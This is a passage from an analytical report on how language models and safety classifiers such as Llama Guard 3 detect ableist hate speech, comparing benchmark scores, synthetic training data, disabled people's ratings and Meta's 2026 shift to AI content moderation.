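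These results come from short sentences that almost always name the group. Bertie Vidgen helped create both HateCheck and the Contextual Policy Engine, so the policy may fit the test's definitions unusually well. With real ableist posts, the search could fail to find the relevant part of the policy. For example, a search for passages related to "give the chair to someone who needs it" might miss the one on disability, and the model would then judge the post without it. Willats and colleagues acknowledge that search can be a weak point with long policies, and that a model cannot make up for gaps in the policy itself.

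The explanations are one way to check whether the model applied the right rule. Hu and Lee hide the words that an explanation quotes from the post and measure how much the model's estimated probability of hate changes. A drop from 0.9 to 0.2 means the quoted words mattered, but if the estimate stays at 0.9, the model probably relied on something else. On explicit hate, almost all of the seven models tested gave a clear verdict, but some of the smaller ones often quoted irrelevant words.

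### How Llama Guard treats different groups

Safety classifiers do not always perform worst for disabled people. In *PersonaHate* (November 2026), Zhang and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 on HateBenchSet, a collection of 7,838 texts about 34 groups. Six language models wrote the texts, mostly from fixed prompts. GPT-4's texts were coherent but formulaic, while those from OPT, an older model, included fragments and unfinished sentences.

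| Category | Texts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 1,663 | 94.7% | 85.1% | 0.896 |
| Origin | 1,157 | 93.4% | 82.7% | 0.878 |
| Disability | 1,167 | 89.4% | 81.2% | 0.851 |
| Gender | 1,362 | 92.4% | 77.3% | 0.842 |
| Race | 1,578 | 87.7% | 79.5% | 0.834 |
| Sexuality | 911 | 84.4% | 73.0% | 0.783 |
| All | 7,838 | 91.1% | 80.6% | 0.855 |

Disability ranked third of six categories on both recall and F1. If about half of the disability texts were hateful, the margin of error for recall would be roughly three points, so the classifier may be no better or worse at detecting attacks on disabled people than attacks in general. The gaps within categories were larger than the gaps between them. F1 was 0.928 for Christians, 0.738 for men and 0.635 for straight people.

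The test set had over a thousand texts about disability only because language models generated them on request. This makes it useful for comparing groups, but not for estimating how much real ableism Llama Guard catches. On the Berkeley corpus, which contains real comments, the classifier's overall F1 was only about 0.56. That score may be lower partly because of how Zhang and colleagues converted the corpus's severity scores into yes-or-no labels. They published no results by group for the Berkeley corpus, so the classifier's score for disability could be much lower on real posts than the 0.851 it got on the test set.

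General-purpose models with a prompt mostly did better than Llama Guard 3, a specialised classifier. Averaged over four test sets, F1 was 0.811 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.786 for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 0.743 for Llama Guard 3, though Gemini 2.5 Pro scored slightly lower, at 0.731. But general-purpose models are slower than small classifiers. One that Zhang and colleagues trained could process 520 texts a second, 96 times as many as Claude Opus 4.6 in their set-up. This gives platforms a reason to run a small classifier first, as OpenAI does for some subjects.

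### Where the shortage can reappear

A language model sees far more text about disability in pretraining than any hate speech dataset contains, but it may still not know enough to recognise a particular attack. In a comment to Meta's Oversight Board, CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that works on online antisemitism, describes an Instagram video that celebrates the Holocaust and refers to Jews with a juice box emoji, because "juice" sounds like "Jews". A policy that protects Jews doesn't explain what the emoji means. Similarly, a model can recognise coded mockery of disabled people only if the code was in its training data or someone adds it to the policy.

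Prompted models can also be much weaker on some targets than on others. On a set of posts about recent topics, Claude Opus 4.6 had an F1 of 0.819 for anti-Asian hate but 0.408 for ageism, and GPT-4o-mini had 0.855 and 0.521. Ageism may be harder to recognise. But Zhang and colleagues gave the models that labelled their training data a definition of hate speech that lists disability and not age. If the tested models received the same definition, they missed some of the posts because they correctly followed an incomplete policy.

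Labelled examples still helped with these newer topics. Zhang and colleagues generated 540 labelled texts on all six topics and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on them. Its F1 for ageism rose from 0.498 to 0.685. A developer whose good policy still gives poor results could try fine-tuning on labelled examples about disability.

Generated training data shifts the difficulty again, from finding examples to labelling them. To make *PersonaHate*, the team had GPT-4o read hateful posts from 4chan, a forum known for extreme content, and describe the kind of person who might have written each one. They added descriptions of more ordinary people from another collection and chose 2,285 in total. Eight language models then wrote short monologues in which each character gave positive or negative views of each of the 34 groups, producing about 791,000 usable texts.

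Six models judged every text, and it counted as hateful only if at least four of them said so. If each judge independently recognises a subtle ableist remark with probability 0.4, the chance that at least four do is

15(0.4)⁴(0.6)² + 6(0.4)⁵(0.6) + (0.4)⁶ ≈ 18%

The other 82% of such remarks would be labeled harmless, and some could enter the training set that way. Two of the six judges were Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's moderation service, so a classifier trained on this data can learn to miss what existing classifiers miss. In a check of 400 texts, the majority vote of three people matched the judges' verdict 87% of the time, but that figure covers all the groups together.

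The data still made a large difference to weak models. For Qwen 2.5 0.5B, a very small language model, F1 on physical disability rose from 0.098 without any training on hate speech to 0.570 with about 2,000 texts about that group. As with cognitive disability, training on the full set of 67,000 texts raised F1 further, to 0.755. The variety of the texts seems to matter as well as their number. When another model was trained on 10,000 texts from one generator, its average F1 was higher if the texts covered 34 groups instead of 5, by 2.3 points according to the paper's table or 6.7 according to its text.

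Larger models gained less because they had less to learn. Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta used to build Llama Guard 3, improved from an average F1 of 0.707 to 0.784, slightly above Llama Guard's score.

A shortage of labelled posts is hardest to avoid in testing, because testing a language model takes as many of them as testing an older classifier. Someone also has to decide which of those posts are ableist.

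### Models compared with disabled people

Disabled people are the obvious judges, but they don't always agree with each other. Phutane and Vashistha (2025), in *Disability Across Cultures*, asked 130 disabled people in the United States and 45 in India to rate comments for ableism and toxicity from 0 to 10. Eight language models rated the same comments, four of them from American companies and four built in India for Hindi and English. The 100 comments came from the dataset behind *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, which labels 85 of them ableist. These are the average ableism ratings for the English versions:

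| Rater | 85 ableist comments | 15 other comments |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9.3 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o | 9.0 | 0.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8.3 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.6 | 0.7 |
| Nanda | 7.0 | 2.3 |
| Gajendra | 7.0 | 3.9 |
| Krutrim | 6.4 | 0.1 |
| Airavata | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Disabled people in India | 7.0 | 2.4 |
| Disabled people in the United States | 6.5 | 1.1 |

Phutane and Vashistha conclude that American models overrate ableist harm and Indian models underrate it. The first claim fits the table, and the second fits the toxicity ratings, where all four Indian models scored the ableist comments below the Indian participants' average of 7.1. But when rating ableism itself, Nanda and Gajendra almost exactly matched the Indian participants.

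Overrating does not necessarily lead to more wrongful flags. The American models gave the 15 other comments low ratings, so their ratings of the two sets differed by about 7 to 8 points, compared with 4.5 for the Indian participants and 5.4 for the American participants. If the dataset's labels are right, a platform could use that gap to choose a threshold that limits wrongful flags.

But many of the Indian participants would dispute some of those labels. They gave "It's amazing how positive you are!" an average ableism rating of 1.6, and several saw it as encouragement, while the American participants gave it 5.3. Indian participants rated "Are you sure your partner loves you?" 8.1 because it could make a disabled person fear being a burden, while American participants rated it 0.7 because anyone might receive such a comment. The policy's author has to settle cases like these, and "ableism"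 alone is too vague an instruction. Many platforms would allow both comments anyway.

The results in Hindi are more worrying for moderation. American models generally rated the same comments as less harmful in Hindi than in English. Their average toxicity rating for "What is wrong with you?" was 8.3 in English and 3.2 in Hindi. The Indian participants' ratings did not differ significantly between the languages, so softer translations probably don't explain the general pattern. A platform that writes one policy for every language could therefore still protect disabled people less in some of them.

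The models also misjudged tone. Hindi has formal and casual words for "you", and participants often took the casual form to mean that a friend was speaking. They rated the casual comments as slightly less toxic than the formal ones, whereas Claude and Llama rated the casual ones as more toxic. Mentioning India in the prompt, roughly as a regional clause in a policy would, did not significantly change most models' ratings of the English comments.

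A second study, *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, found that disabled people accept much of what a model identifies as ableist. The researchers had GPT-4o write seven short stories, each about a character with a different type of disability. They checked with disabled people that the stories contained subtle ableism, such as excessive praise for ordinary tasks. Then 110 disabled people marked the ableist phrases, explained the problem and suggested corrections. These participants often disagreed with one another, with a Fleiss's kappa between 0.18 and 0.40 depending on the story.

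The researchers combined these answers into one set of annotations per story and had GPT-4o produce another. Just over 100 other disabled people reviewed both sets without knowing that one came from people. On average, they agreed with 72.3% of the judgements in each. Overall, 43.9% preferred GPT-4o's set and 23.4% preferred the human one. The human set did slightly better at identifying ableist phrases in six of the seven stories, and GPT-4o's did better at correcting them in six. Agreement was lower for the stories about autistic, blind and Deaf characters, especially on which phrases were ableist.

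The human set was partly written by GPT-4o, which drafted summaries of the explanations and corrections that the researchers then edited against the original answers. The preference for GPT-4o may also reflect its clearer format more than its judgement. The reviewers rated the phrases that each set had flagged, so their agreement resembles precision and does not measure how many ableist phrases GPT-4o missed. It also does not measure how often the model would flag a story with no ableism, because GPT-4o was prompted to find every ableist phrase in stories chosen because they had some.

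In the study, the researchers first gave GPT-4o published guides on avoiding ableist language, but its annotations were often inconsistent and too critical. Two direct prompts, one about the sentences and one about the whole story, worked better. Adding guidance on disability to a policy may therefore increase wrongful flags, so developers should test each addition on ordinary posts as well as ableist ones.

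The models in both studies are now well behind the best available, so the exact scores are out of date. The disagreements among disabled people are still relevant, and a better model cannot settle them on its own.

### Use by platforms in 2026

Meta's platforms are the clearest case of large-scale use. In March 2026, Meta announced that over the next few years it would introduce more advanced AI to enforce its rules, replacing current methods where the new systems consistently did better (Meta, 2026). Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the tools were built on large language models. Meta had begun to deploy them by the time of its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). In June, the company said that AI was doing half of its content review and that the share would grow by the end of the year, according to Hutchinson's *Meta plans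 to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026).

The March announcement says that Meta's rules are not changing, so the new systems are still supposed to protect disabled people. In early tests, the systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the company's review teams, with an error rate more than 60% lower. Meta also says they work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. The announcement gives no results for hate speech. It says Meta's proactive enforcement focuses on illegal and severe content such as terrorism, child exploitation, drugs and scams, so many attacks on disabled people may reach the new systems only if someone reports them.

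Some Meta employees are unhappy with the change. In late November, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that they had told the *Guardian* the systems often miss nuance, particularly outside English, and remove posts they should leave up. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. Both claims could be true, because Meta's figures are averages and could hide failures in some languages or for some groups.

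In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (1 October 2026), the Oversight Board asked for public comments on the practice. The Board independently reviews Meta's moderation decisions and has had early, confidential access to the new system. It expects language models to reduce wrongful removals, explain decisions better and spare human reviewers some distressing work. It also warns of bias, invented facts and trouble with sarcasm and coded language.

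The Board asked how the new systems compare with older classifiers and human review, when they should pass a post to a person, how well they work in languages with little training data, and how to test and audit them. It did not ask specifically about results for each protected group, though those would fit under the question on audits. It has not yet published its report, which will offer guidance to the whole industry.
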